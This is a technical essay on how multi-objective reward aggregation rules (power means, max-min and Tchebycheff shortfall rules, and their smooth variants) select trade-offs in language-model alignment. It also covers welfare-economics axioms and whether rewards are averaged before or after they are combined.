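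When the attainable set is convex, optimising a power mean of average rewards is the same as optimising a weighted sum whose weights depend on the solution. Let r* be the attainable reward vector with the highest power mean, and fix the weights at their implicit values there. If another attainable vector had a higher weighted sum with these weights, the trainer could take a small step from r* towards it and stay inside the set, because the set is convex. For a small enough step, the power mean changes almost exactly as the weighted sum does, so it would rise too. This is impossible because r* already has the highest power mean, so r* must also maximise the weighted sum.

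Response D, which scores (6, 6), provides an example. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A maximized the weighted sum but left the second reward at 1. If the trainer keeps these weights, sets p = 0 and allows mixing, the best policy gives D 76% of the time and A 24%, for average rewards of 6.72 and 4.8. The implicit weights at this point, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.625 and 0.375. The policy also maximizes a weighted sum with these weights, but so do A, D and all their other mixes, which tie at 6. If D scored (7, 7) instead, giving D every time would maximize the power mean, and the implicit weights would be 0.7 and 0.3.

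When the set of attainable average rewards is convex, the power mean can't reach any trade-off that a weighted sum can't. It still helps the trainer choose a trade-off, because the trainer doesn't have to know the right exchange rate between rewards before seeing what is attainable. The same holds with a KL penalty, if the trainer subtracts it from each average reward. Xiong and Singh use this connection to solve the non-linear problem as a series of weighted sums. The argument applies when the trainer averages each reward across responses before combining the rewards. Combining the rewards for each response before averaging gives a different objective.

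### The axioms behind the family

Many other formulas favour balance. The argument for power means in particular comes from welfare economics, where they are the only formulas that satisfy a short list of conditions. Cousins adapted these conditions to machine learning, drawing on work by Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts and others. Xiong and Singh apply the result to objectives instead of people, and write that conditions such as monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance "apply to multi-objective aggregation as well". Some of these conditions are harder to transfer than this suggests.

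Monotonicity requires the result to rise when one reward rises and none falls. This is hard to object to when the rewards represent people's welfare, but more of a quality isn't always better. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained a language model to edit drug molecules so that deficient properties improved while satisfactory ones stayed within a narrow band. Because a large change in a satisfactory property is a failure in either direction, they converted each property into a score between 0 and 1, with high values inside the band, before taking the geometric mean. Monotonicity holds for these scores but not for the raw properties.

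Symmetry means that only the rewards and their weights matter, not which person or quality each reward belongs to. This is impartiality when the rewards belong to different people, but it is a restriction when they measure different qualities, because all the qualities must share one p. A trainer may want low safety scores to count disproportionately but be happy to trade humour at a constant rate, and no single p allows both.

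Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. It therefore excludes the strict priorities some developers want, such as comparing two answers on tone only if they tie on safety.

Independence of unconcerned agents, or independence for short, requires that if two options give someone the same reward, the level of that reward does not affect which option ranks higher. This is attractive when the rewards belong to different people, because someone with nothing at stake gets no say. It is less attractive when the rewards measure qualities of an answer, because qualities interact more. For example, a user may prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one when both are correct, but is better off with the hesitant one when both are wrong. The ranking then depends on the level of accuracy even though the two answers being compared are equally accurate, which independence rules out.

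With only two rewards, independence already follows from monotonicity, so it doesn't restrict the rule any further. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) closes this gap by requiring that the result stay the same when a group is split into two groups with the same reward and the same total weight. The rule for two groups then has to agree with the rule for three or more.

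Together, these conditions imply that the rule applies the same increasing function to every reward and ranks options by the weighted sum of the results. A scale condition narrows down the function by requiring that the ranking stay the same when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. Results by the economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman show that only powers and the logarithm meet this condition. Adding up log(1 + r), for example, violates it. This is equivalent to ranking options by the product of their values of 1 + r. B ranks above A because 5 × 5 is more than 10 × 2, but if all rewards shrink to a tenth, A ranks above B because 1.9 × 1.1 is more than 1.4 × 1.4.

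The scale condition is among the most doubtful premises, for people as well as for qualities. It treats ratios of rewards as meaningful, which requires a common unit and a true zero. d'Aspremont and Gevers, in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, examine how such axioms limit the information that a social choice may use, including how far welfare is measurable and comparable. According to Nebel (2024), a scale with meaningful ratios between people is the strongest on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't provide such a scale, because its zero point is arbitrary. "Twice as helpful" therefore has no fixed meaning, and moving the zero can change which policy ranks first.

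Cousins adds two conditions that fix the units: doubling every reward doubles the result, and if every reward is 1, the result is 1. The first strengthens the scale condition. Beyond that, the two conditions only select the power mean itself rather than some increasing function of it, so they don't affect which policy ranks highest.

The preference for balance enters only with the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which restricts p to at most 1. Under this principle, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes the outcome worse. Cousins's later paper requires only a weaker version, in which some small transfer from the best-off to the worst-off does not make the outcome worse.

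The transfer principle is a moral claim about people, so when the objectives are qualities of a response, the reason for choosing p below 1 has to come from the task. For example, improving a quality that is already good may add little value, or one bad failure may spoil the whole response.

In molecule design, strengths cannot compensate for weaknesses, because an edit succeeds only if it improves the deficient properties and preserves the others. Using the same base model and training algorithm, Gao and colleagues raised the success rate from 24.2% to 39.7% by replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. Converting the properties to comparable scores raised it further, to 48.9%. The result supports matching the formula to the task, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Gao and colleagues justify the geometric mean as a continuous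 approximation of the minimum, but the approximation is loose, because with equal weights, doubling one score fully makes up for halving another.

### Choosing p

The axioms allow any p up to 1. Cousins's later paper offers optional conditions that narrow this range, mostly by considering extreme cases. One requires any increase in a reward to raise the aggregate, even when another reward is zero. This condition rules out p of 0 or below, where a single group at zero makes the aggregate zero regardless of gains to other groups. Cousins describes this as a form of "minority rule". Someone who thinks that no gain elsewhere should excuse leaving a group at zero will want the opposite condition, and so p of at most 0.

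Another condition limits how far one enormous reward can raise the result. If the second reward stays at 1 and the weights are equal, then at p = −1 no increase in the first can push the result above 2, whereas at p = 0 the result has no upper limit. Only a p below 0 guarantees a limit. Cousins connects such enormous rewards to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from resources that a utilitarian would give it everything. A reward model that assigns extremely high scores to a few odd outputs would create a similar problem. Cousins accepts that the choice of p may reflect differences in people's values, and doesn't claim that the axioms identify one ideal p.

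Concrete trade-offs may be easier to judge than axioms. For example, a trainer can start from A, where the rewards are 1 and 9, and ask how far they would let the 9 fall to raise the 1 to 2. With equal weights, the aggregate stays the same if the 9 falls to 8 at p = 1, about 6.7 at p = 0.5, 4.5 at p = 0 and only about 1.6 at p = −1. A trainer who finds a fall to 1.6 absurd should not use p = −1, at least on this reward scale.

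A small change in p can change which option is chosen. With equal weights, a model choosing among A, B and C selects A or C at p = 0.51 but B at p = 0.49. At very low values, changes in p hardly matter, because the power mean is already close to the minimum. For two equally weighted rewards, it is at most about 11% above the minimum at p = −6.6.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) avoids fixing p in advance. Its algorithm starts at a very low p and finds the best policy for it. It then searches for a higher p up to which this policy still achieves a required fraction of the best possible score, say 90%. It finds the best policy for that higher p and repeats the process until it reaches p = 1. People can then compare outcomes and choose from a short list that contains a nearly optimal policy for every p up to 1.

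Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi service, the allocation of aid after a disaster, and health workers' calls to participants in an Indian maternal health programme. The lists never contained more than 10 policies. In the health problem, one policy achieved at least 92% of the best score at every p they checked, so the choice of p mattered little. In the taxi problem, a list of two policies guaranteed only 61% of the best score, while a list of three guaranteed 97%. In all three problems, the algorithm chose from a limited set of policies trained beforehand. Kim and colleagues didn't test language models, where each additional policy could mean another expensive training run.

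### Estimating p from decisions

A developer can also try to infer p from decisions that people have already made. If a decision-maker weights two groups equally, choosing (4, 4) over (9, 1) implies that p is below 0.5, and choosing (3, 3) over (9, 1) would imply that p is below 0. If the weights are unknown, one choice isn't enough, because someone who prefers B to A may be using a weighted sum with little weight on the first reward. But that person would also prefer C to B, so anyone who prefers B to both A and C can't be using a weighted sum of these rewards.

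*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. It assumes that each decision gives every person a known utility and that the decision-maker ranks decisions by a weighted power mean of these utilities. The data are either numerical ratings of decisions or choices between pairs of them. For pairwise choices, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and roughly in proportion to the number of people times that logarithm if they are unknown. The algorithm tries many values of p, fits the weights for each by gradient descent, and keeps the combination that best explains the data.

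Pardeshi and colleagues tested the algorithm with data from a non-profit organisation that distributes donated food. Earlier research had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued the possible recipients of a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues used these estimates as utilities but simulated the overall judgments. They set the true p to 2.72 for ratings, which is outside the range that favours balance, and to −1.62 for choices between pairs. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a known p, but not what p the organisation's staff would use.

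When the data were ratings, the estimates of p got closer to the true value as the data grew and the noise fell. The estimates varied more when the data were choices between pairs and the true p was negative. Another simulation, with a true p of +1.62, gave more consistent estimates, and Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing a negative p affects the model's fit less. If so, p is hardest to estimate in part of the range that matters most for protecting low rewards. An error there may do little harm on decisions like those in the data, but it could matter more when a new decision involves a much larger imbalance.

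For qualities, Xiong and Singh propose learning the weights from how often people mention each objective when explaining their preferences. These frequencies could indicate which objectives people care about, but they provide little information about p, which depends on how people's priorities change when one reward is already low.

Estimating p also requires knowing the rewards, and ordinary preference data may not reveal them when people disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare favours the first response. If each annotator makes only one comparison, each response wins half the time. The same would happen if everyone were indifferent, so the data can't show that the second response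 divides people. The paper reports that two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the distribution of annotator types. A developer could then optimise a power mean with any chosen p. Halpern and colleagues add that an annotator's decision time can also indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not record.

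## The worst objective and the largest shortfall

At the far end of the power-mean family, where p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest reward counts. The *worst-objective rule*, also called the max-min or egalitarian rule, selects the option with the highest value of

min(r₁, …, r_K).

The *shortfall rule* is a close relative, and the two are easy to confuse. It measures how far each reward falls below its best achievable value and makes the largest of these gaps as small as possible. If z_i is the best value of reward i and λ_i is a positive weight, the rule selects the option with the lowest value of

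max over i of λ_i(z_i − r_i).

Mathematicians call this Tchebycheff scalarization. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, credit it to Bowman (1976) and to Steuer and Choo (1983). *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists it among the methods that alignment researchers use to combine rewards for language models.

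In the running example, each reward has a best value of 9.

| Response | Rewards | Lowest reward | Gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | 1 | (0, 8) | 8 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | (5, 5) | 5 |
| C | (1, 9) | 1 | (8, 0) | 8 |

Both rules select B. They must agree here because, with equal best values and equal weights, the largest gap is 9 minus the lowest reward.

The two rules can disagree when one reward has a lower best value than the other. Suppose C scores (1, 5), so the best values are 9 and 5. A's largest gap is now 4, because its second reward is 1 and the best value is 5. B's largest gap is still 5, on the first reward. The shortfall rule therefore selects A, while the worst-objective rule still selects B.

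Neither rule is right in general. If the rewards belong to groups and one group's reward is always the lowest, at 1, whatever the model does, the worst-objective rule ranks all policies equally, even if some treat the other groups much worse than others do. The shortfall rule avoids this because that group's gap is always zero, so the other groups decide the ranking. But the shortfall rule also treats a group at 1 that could reach 2 as better served than a group at 6 that could reach 9. Someone who cares how well off people are, rather than how much they have missed, will find that hard to accept.

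The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, and shifting it affects the two rules differently. Adding 10 to every second reward turns A, B and C into (9, 11), (4, 14) and (1, 19), and the worst-objective rule switches from B to A. The largest-shortfall rule still gives the same choice, because the best second reward also rises by 10 and the gaps stay the same. Units matter to both rules, since doubling a reward also doubles its gap.

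In the shortfall rule, a larger weight protects an objective more by making its gap count for more. Some trainers might try to weight the worst-objective rule in the same way, by maximising the lowest value of w_i · r_i. With positive rewards this has the opposite effect, because a larger weight raises w_i · r_i and makes that objective less likely to be the lowest, which is the one the rule improves.

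### A second family with the same letter

The shortfall rule is also the end of a family. With equal weights, the p-norm of the gaps is

(g₁^p + g₂^p + … + g_K^p)^(1/p), where g_i = z_i − r_i,

and the aim is to make it small. Here p runs from 1 upwards. At p = 1 the formula adds up the gaps, which ranks options exactly as the sum of the rewards does. As p goes to infinity, the formula approaches the largest gap.

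| p | A or C | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.1 |
| ∞ | 8 | 5 |

B wins when 2 · 5^p < 8^p, that is, when p exceeds log 2 / log 1.6, or about 1.47. A worse compromise wins only at a higher p. If the only alternative to A and C scored (2, 2), both its gaps would be 7, and it would win only for p above about 5.2.

So a higher p protects the worst objective when the formula applies to gaps, and a lower p protects it when the formula applies to rewards. The direction reverses because powers above 1 give extra weight to the largest number, which is the worst failure among gaps but the greatest success among rewards. At p = 2, the norm of the gaps ranks B above A, while the power mean of the rewards ranks A above B, by 6.4 to 4. Readers therefore can't interpret a statement that a model "used p = 2" without knowing whether its developers applied that power to gaps or rewards. The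 two families coincide only at p = 1, where both are weighted sums.

### Why the shortfall rule reaches every Pareto-optimal point

The shortfall rule can select any Pareto-optimal point if the trainer chooses the right weights, no matter how deep the dents in the front are. A power mean with a fixed p can select only some of the points in a dent, and a weighted sum can select none of them.

Let r* be a Pareto-optimal reward vector, and set each best value z_i slightly above what is achievable, so that all of r*'s gaps are positive. Make each weight inversely proportional to the corresponding gap:

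λ_i proportional to 1 / (z_i − r*_i).

All of r*'s weighted gaps then equal the same number, c. Suppose another attainable vector r had a largest weighted gap below c. Every one of its weighted gaps would be below c, so r would be higher than r* on every reward. That is impossible, because r* is Pareto-optimal. So r* minimises the largest weighted gap.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the front. For B the gaps are equal, so equal weights select it, and they would also select (2, 2). For A, setting the best values at 9.1 gives gaps of 0.1 and 8.1, so the first weight must be 81 times the second. Without the small margin above 9, A's first gap would be zero and its weight infinite.

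The weights also have a clearer meaning than those of a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, all the weighted gaps are equal at the solution. If a policy can mix A and C, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to average rewards of 5.8 and 4.2. The gaps are 3.2 and 4.8, so the objective with 1.5 times the weight has two-thirds the gap. A weighted sum with the same weights would give A every time.

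The rule can also select points that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the weights range over all positive values, the rule's solutions are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies. Zhong and colleagues state a version of the result without the word "weakly", which is too strong. The rule's choice is always weakly Pareto-optimal because an option that beat it on every reward would have a smaller gap on each, and the rule would have selected that option instead. But an option that is better on one reward and equal on the others may leave the largest gap unchanged, so the rule may not prefer it.

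Suppose the model can also give a response that scores (4, 9). It dominates B, which scores (4, 4), but both have a lowest reward of 4 and, with equal weights, a largest gap of 5. Both rules therefore rank them equally, and training could end at either. Under the shortfall rule, weights that favour the second reward break the tie, but weights that favour the first do not, because the five-point gap on the first reward then determines both scores.

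Qiu and colleagues show that there is always a set of weight vectors for which every solution is Pareto-optimal, and that these solutions together cover the whole front. As in the proof above, if r tied with r* under the weights chosen for r*, it would be at least as high on every reward, so it would have to equal r* because r* is Pareto-optimal. However, each of those weight vectors comes from a point on the front, so a trainer who doesn't yet know the front can't tell whether a given weight vector yields only Pareto-optimal solutions. Solving the problem for many weight vectors covers the front but may add some dominated policies, which the trainer would have to find and discard.

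Gradient-based training has a related weakness under any formula, even one that breaks ties correctly. Dinh and Huynh (2026) point out in *GaussianPSL* that such training can stop when no small change to the parameters would improve every objective at once. Another point far away in parameter space may still dominate the one where training stops.

### Breaking ties

*Leximin* is the most direct fix. It compares the lowest rewards and, if they tie, the second-lowest, and so on. It ranks (4, 9) above (4, 4) because the lowest rewards tie at 4 and the second-lowest is higher in (4, 9). It never selects a dominated option, because when both vectors are sorted from lowest to highest, the dominating vector is at least as high in every place and higher in at least one.

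But leximin uses the other rewards only when the lowest ones tie exactly. It prefers (4.001, 4.001) to (4, 9), but would reverse that ranking if each reward in the first vector fell by 0.001. Learned rewards almost never tie exactly, so in practice leximin would usually behave like the worst-objective rule. It is also awkward to train on, because no single numerical score reproduces its ranking over all possible reward vectors. A trainer would have to maximise the lowest reward, hold it at that level, and then maximise the next lowest.

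Steuer and Choo's augmented rule does produce a single number. It adds a small multiple of the sum of the gaps to the largest gap:

max over i of λ_i(z_i − r_i) + ρ · Σ(z_i − r_i).

With ρ = 0.01 and both weights set to 1, (4, 4) scores 5.1 and (4, 9) scores 5.05, so the better response, (4, 9), wins with the lower score. A dominated option cannot win for any positive ρ, because the option that dominates it has a smaller sum of shortfalls and no larger maximum shortfall.

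The extra term makes the rule slightly more like a weighted sum, so the rule can miss some compromises it would otherwise select. If the compromise scores (2, 2), the augmented rule prefers it to A and C only if 7 + 14ρ is less than 8 + 8ρ, which requires ρ below 1/6. A compromise at (1.1, 1.1) would need ρ below about 0.013. For any finite list of options, a small enough ρ avoids this problem, but how small it must be depends on the list.

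*DPRM* (2026) still uses this repair in its method for choosing the order in which a discrete diffusion model fills in the tokens of a sequence. For scientific tasks with several desired properties, its reward combines a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall with a small weighted average. The average breaks ties in favour of the option with the larger average benefit. Each property has a score from 0 to 1, so the best value is always 1.

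### Smooth versions

Smoothing breaks ties too, but its main purpose is to make training easier. The minimum has a kink wherever two rewards are equal, because its gradient comes entirely from whichever reward is lower. An optimiser may raise the lower reward past the other, then do the reverse, and keep switching between them. According to Lin and colleagues, getting within ε of the optimum can take on the order of 1/ε² steps for a convex problem with such kinks, against 1/ε for a smooth one. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps against 100, up to constants. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so these figures only indicate why kinks cause difficulty.

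The soft minimum replaces the kink with a curve:

softmin(r) = −μ · log(e^(−r₁/μ) + … + e^(−r_K/μ)).

The positive number μ sets the amount of smoothing. The largest term in the sum belongs to the lowest reward, and there are K terms, so the sum lies between that one term and K times it. Taking logarithms gives the error bound

min(r) − μ log K ≤ softmin(r) ≤ min(r).

With two rewards and μ = 0.1, the soft minimum is at most 0.07 below the true one. With ten rewards and μ = 1, it can be as much as 2.3 below. Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to the shortfall rule, using

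μ · log Σ e^(λ_i(z_i − r_i)/μ),

which exceeds the largest weighted gap by at most μ log K.

At μ = 1, the soft minimum of (4, 4) is about 3.31 and that of (4, 9) is about 3.99. The dominated response, (4, 4), loses because every reward has some influence on the result. Qiu and colleagues use this to argue for the smooth shortfall rule, because the trainer can check in advance whether any weight is zero, which determines whether the rule's solutions are Pareto-optimal or only weakly so.

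The relative weights that the soft minimum gives two rewards depend on the difference between them. At A, with μ = 4, the lower reward counts e^(8/4), or about 7.4, times as much as the higher one, and adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change this. Under the geometric mean, the lower reward counts 9 times as much at A, but only 1.08 times as much after adding 100 to both. The soft minimum is therefore better suited than a power mean to rewards whose zero is arbitrary, provided the rewards share the same arbitrary zero.

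As the smoothing parameter μ grows, the ranking approaches that of a plain average, and B beats A only while μ is below about 7.7. But if μ is too small, the jumps return. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, found that no fixed value worked well when they trained a robot to search an area while limiting its exposure, because the scale of the rewards shifts as the robot learns. Their method lowers μ as training proceeds and raises it when the gradients of different objectives conflict.

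### The minimum as the lowest weighted sum

The worst-objective rule looks like a departure from weighted sums, but it has an exact expression in terms of them:

min(r₁, …, r_K) = the lowest value of w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K over all non-negative weights that add up to 1.

The lowest reward equals the smallest weighted sum that any choice of weights can give, because a weighted average is never below the lowest number in it, and putting all the weight on the lowest reward makes the two equal. For A, the weighted sum is 1 + 8w, which is lowest at w = 0, where it equals 1. For B, it is 4 whatever the weights. Likewise, the largest weighted gap is the highest weighted sum of the λ_i(z_i − r_i), and Qiu and colleagues use this form to avoid the kinks. Some training algorithms build on the identity by updating the weights and the policy in turn. Because of the identity, the rule can also be read as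 protection against unknown weights.

The worst-objective rule thus finds the lowest weighted sum each option can receive under any weights, then picks the option for which this is highest. Reversing the order means finding the highest weighted sum any option achieves under each set of weights, then choosing the weights that make this as low as possible. If the model must settle on one of A, B or C, the first problem gives 4, from B, and the second gives 5, at w = 0.5. The two values differ because B lies in the dent.

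If the model can mix responses, the even mix of A and C has a lowest average reward of 5, and the difference disappears. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees this whenever the attainable set is convex, closed and bounded. Let v be the common value, r* the worst-objective solution, and w* the weights that solve the reversed problem. The lowest reward in r* is v, so its weighted sum under w* is at least v. No attainable vector has a weighted sum above v under w*, by the choice of w*. So r* has a weighted sum of exactly v and is one of the vectors that maximise it.

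The weighted average of r* equals its lowest reward, so w* can give positive weight only to rewards at that level. Small changes to an objective above the worst one therefore don't affect the aggregate reward, which causes the ties described above.

The worst-objective solution is among the maximisers of the weighted sum at w*, but it may not be the only one. With A, B and C, w* is 0.5, and A alone scores as well as the even mix on that weighted sum. Maximising it could therefore produce a policy whose lowest reward is 1. If C instead scores (1, 5), any w* between 0.25 and 0.375 solves the reversed problem, and B is the only maximiser strictly inside that range. The worst-objective rule finds B's rewards of (4, 4) without anyone having to guess such weights.

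The same argument applies to the shortfall rule, with weights proportional to w*_i · λ_i. In that example, with mixing and equal λ, the rule selects a policy that chooses A and B half the time each, for average rewards of 6.5 and 2.5. This is also one of the policies that maximise the weighted sum with weights of 0.375 and 0.625.

The shortfall rule reaches solutions that a weighted sum misses, but only when the model can't mix policies freely, and algorithms for that case are less developed. Qiu and colleagues prove that their method learns the shortfall solution efficiently, but it relies on mixed policies and the minimax theorem. They leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question.

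### Estimating the best values

The worst-objective rule needs only the rewards. The shortfall rule also needs the best achievable value of each reward, and finding those values exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for every objective. Errors in these values can change which option the rule selects. For example, if a trainer believes that the first reward can reach 13 when its true best is 9, the largest gaps become 8 for A, 9 for B and 12 for C, and the rule selects A. Overestimating both values by the same amount does not change the selection when the weights are equal, because it adds the same amount to every gap.

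When training Panacea, Zhong and colleagues found the shortfall rule less suitable for RLHF than for direct preference optimisation, because the maximum of a learned reward is hard to determine. The objective in direct preference optimisation is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to people's choices, which is at most 0 because a probability is at most 1. Setting each objective's best value to 0 turns the rule into maximising the lowest weighted objective.

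Zero is an upper limit, though, and may not be achievable. If people choose the same response only 70% of the time on one objective, the best possible average on new comparisons is about −0.61. With 95% agreement on another objective, it is about −0.20. Even a model that reaches both limits would fall about three times as far short of zero on the first objective. The rule would keep prioritizing the objective where people disagree most, even if the model could not improve on it.

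With other rewards, developers usually estimate the best values during training. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to distribute resources among competing needs in a simulated city. They use the highest reward so far as the best value and accept that training may become unstable when the agent discovers a higher one. A poor early estimate can also mislead the agent. In the running example, if no response so far has scored above 4 on the first reward, while the second has reached 9, the largest gaps are 8 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. The rule therefore favours C and gives the agent little reason to explore the responses that would correct the estimate.

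Murillo-González and colleagues rescale each reward to run from 0 at the lowest value seen so far to 1 at the highest, and set the target slightly above 1 so that every gap stays positive. This puts rewards with different units on a common scale, but one that is sensitive to extreme values. If a flawed reward model once gives an odd response 90 points on the first reward, A's score of 9 is rescaled to about 0.09, and the first objective will seem far from its target from then on.

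Even with workable estimates, it is hard for the shortfall rule to reach as much of the front in practice as it can in theory. Jiang, Wang and colleagues compared several formulas and found that the smooth shortfall rule performed most reliably on fronts with deep dents. They evaluated deterministic policies, so mixing could not fill the dents. On a simple problem whose front bulges outwards, their agent achieved essentially all of the ideal hypervolume. On two problems whose fronts were both dented and broken into pieces, it achieved only 28% and 30%, still the best of the four methods tested. The agent also received little feedback on these two problems until it had committed many resources to an objective, so the shape of the front may not be the only cause of the low scores.

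## Combining rewards before or after averaging

A trainer can combine the rewards of each response and then average the results (aggregate-then-average), or average each reward over responses and then combine the averages (average-then-aggregate). The order makes no difference with a weighted sum. For example, suppose a policy gives response A, which scores (9, 1), half the time and response C, which scores (1, 9), the other half. Its average rewards are (5, 5), so their weighted sum is 5 for any weights that sum to 1. The weighted sums of A and C also average 5.

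Under the worst-objective rule, which policy scores higher depends on whether the trainer averages rewards across responses before or after taking the lowest. If the trainer averages first, the mix scores 5, its lowest average reward. If the trainer takes the lowest reward of each response first, the mix scores only 1, because each of its responses has a lowest reward of 1. Always giving B, which scores (4, 4), yields 4 either way, so it loses to the mix in the first case and beats it in the second.

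Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, use the same three reward vectors to show this reversal for Nash welfare, which ranks single options as the geometric mean does. With equal weights, the scores under several rules are:

| Rule | Mix, averaging first | Mix, combining first | B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 3 | 4 |
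| Minimum | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The ranking under the shortfall rule also reverses. The mix's largest gap is 4 if the trainer averages first and 8 if the trainer combines first, while B's is 5.

The general fact behind the table is Jensen's inequality. For any concave rule F,

E[F(r)] ≤ F(E[r]).

The minimum and the power means with p up to 1 are concave, so combining rewards before averaging never gives a higher score than combining them after. Both orders give the same score if the policy always gives the same response. For the minimum, they also agree if the same reward is lowest in every response. For example, an even mix of A and B scores 2.5 in both orders.

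The exact form of the rule also matters when rewards are combined first. The geometric mean and its logarithm rank any two reward vectors the same way, so a trainer who averages first can use either. But suppose a policy gives responses scoring (9, 9) and (1, 1) equally often. Its average geometric mean is 5, which is higher than B's 4, while its average logarithm is log 3, which is lower than B's log 4. Every response here scores the same on both objectives, so the two rules disagree because they treat risk differently. A trainer who combines first is therefore choosing how to treat risk as well as imbalance.

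Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call averaging before aggregating *scalarised expected returns* (SER) and aggregating before averaging *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). A return is the total reward from one run of a task, which for a language model may be a single response or a whole conversation. According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is the more common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning, while ESR is more common in game theory.

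### Balance across prompts

A language model answers many prompts, so rewards can be averaged over the responses to each prompt, a level between the single response and the overall average. Suppose A, B and C are available on each of two equally common prompts, and the trainer looks at the lowest reward.

| Policy | Lowest reward in each response, averaged | Lowest average on each prompt, averaged | Lowest overall average |
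|---|---|---|---|
| A on one prompt, C on the other | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Even mix of A and C on both | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B on both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first policy looks perfectly balanced overall but is completely one-sided on each prompt. For example, it might side with one group on a prompt about abortion and with the other group on a prompt about gun control. Applying Jensen's inequality twice shows that the numbers in each row never decrease from left to right.

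Fairness measurements also depend on whether the index is computed before or after averaging. *APPA* (2026), which trains a model on the preferences of several groups, computes a fairness index on each question and then averages it over questions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares the groups' rewards for the same question and response. Both indices equal 1 when all groups get identical rewards. The first policy in the table would score below 1 on both, but it would score 1 on an index computed from overall averages.

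### When each order is appropriate

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days make up for late ones and the commuter can plan for a good average, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well. Their other example is a patient who has one chance to choose a treatment and gets no benefit from the average outcome of other patients.

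A harmless answer to one user doesn't undo the harm from a dangerous answer to another. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the mistake of letting one offset the other "safety compensation". In their example, a cost model scores two responses, and a cost above 0 means a response is unsafe. Costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so the pair passes a limit on average cost even though the second response is unsafe. Their method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The pair's average cost is then 2.5, because the safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one.

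The baseline for this method was Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost. On a small Llama model, Safe RLHF brought the average cost down to −6.92, well within the limit of 0, but 23% of its responses were still unsafe, compared with 9% for the new method. On Alpaca-7B, the unsafe share was 9% for Safe RLHF and 4% for the new method. The cost model used to calculate these figures was also used in training, but GPT-4, as a separate judge, found improvements of more than 20 percentage points on both models. The methods also adjust the strength of the penalty differently, so the order of operations may not explain the whole gain.

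An average over ordinary prompts gives even less protection when an attacker chooses the prompt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to average constraints for this reason, since defending against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) requires safety in each instance.

Correctness usually has to hold within each response as well. A programmer can't use one program that works but is insecure and another that is secure but doesn't work. In the molecule edits by Gao and colleagues, each molecule also had to meet every requirement.

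Benefits to groups are different, because they can add up over time. If two groups use a model every day and each gets its preferred style half the time, both may do better than with a permanent compromise that neither likes. This applies only if the same people receive both the good and the bad responses. If each person uses the model only once, the mix of A and C gives every group an average of 5, but no individual receives 5. In that case, averaging first treats each group as one person.

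Some tasks need balance at several levels. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes an employer who assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. Large doses can injure a worker within a day, moderate doses over a month, and small doses over years. The employer therefore needs to apply a non-linear measure of harm to daily doses, monthly totals and long-run averages. Mertens and colleagues know of no existing method that handles all three together. Similarly, a chatbot's developer might care about each reply, each conversation and the average over all conversations.

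Kim, Suh and colleagues offer a partial solution with objectives of the form G(E[F(r)]). The function F applies to each run before averaging, and G combines the averages. A developer could use F to penalise each unsafe response and G to balance the average benefits of different groups.

### Does a fair lottery make an unequal outcome fair?

The choice is hardest when a single decision affects everyone. Suppose a divided town asks a model to draft its one official statement, and A, B and C each give a reward to each of the town's two groups. Tossing a coin between A and C gives each group an expected reward of 5, but whichever statement the coin selects, one group gets only 1.

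The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967 as an objection to John Harsanyi, who had argued for ranking social choices by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Suppose a good can go to only one of two people. The expected sum is the same whether the first person simply gets it or a coin toss decides, so the two options rank equally under Harsanyi's theory. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person "a fair shake".

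Harsanyi replied in 1975 that social choices should meet the same standards of rationality as individual ones. One of these standards is that if two outcomes are equally good, a lottery between them is exactly as good as either. A coin toss still leaves one person with the good and the other with nothing, just as if someone had chosen the winner directly.

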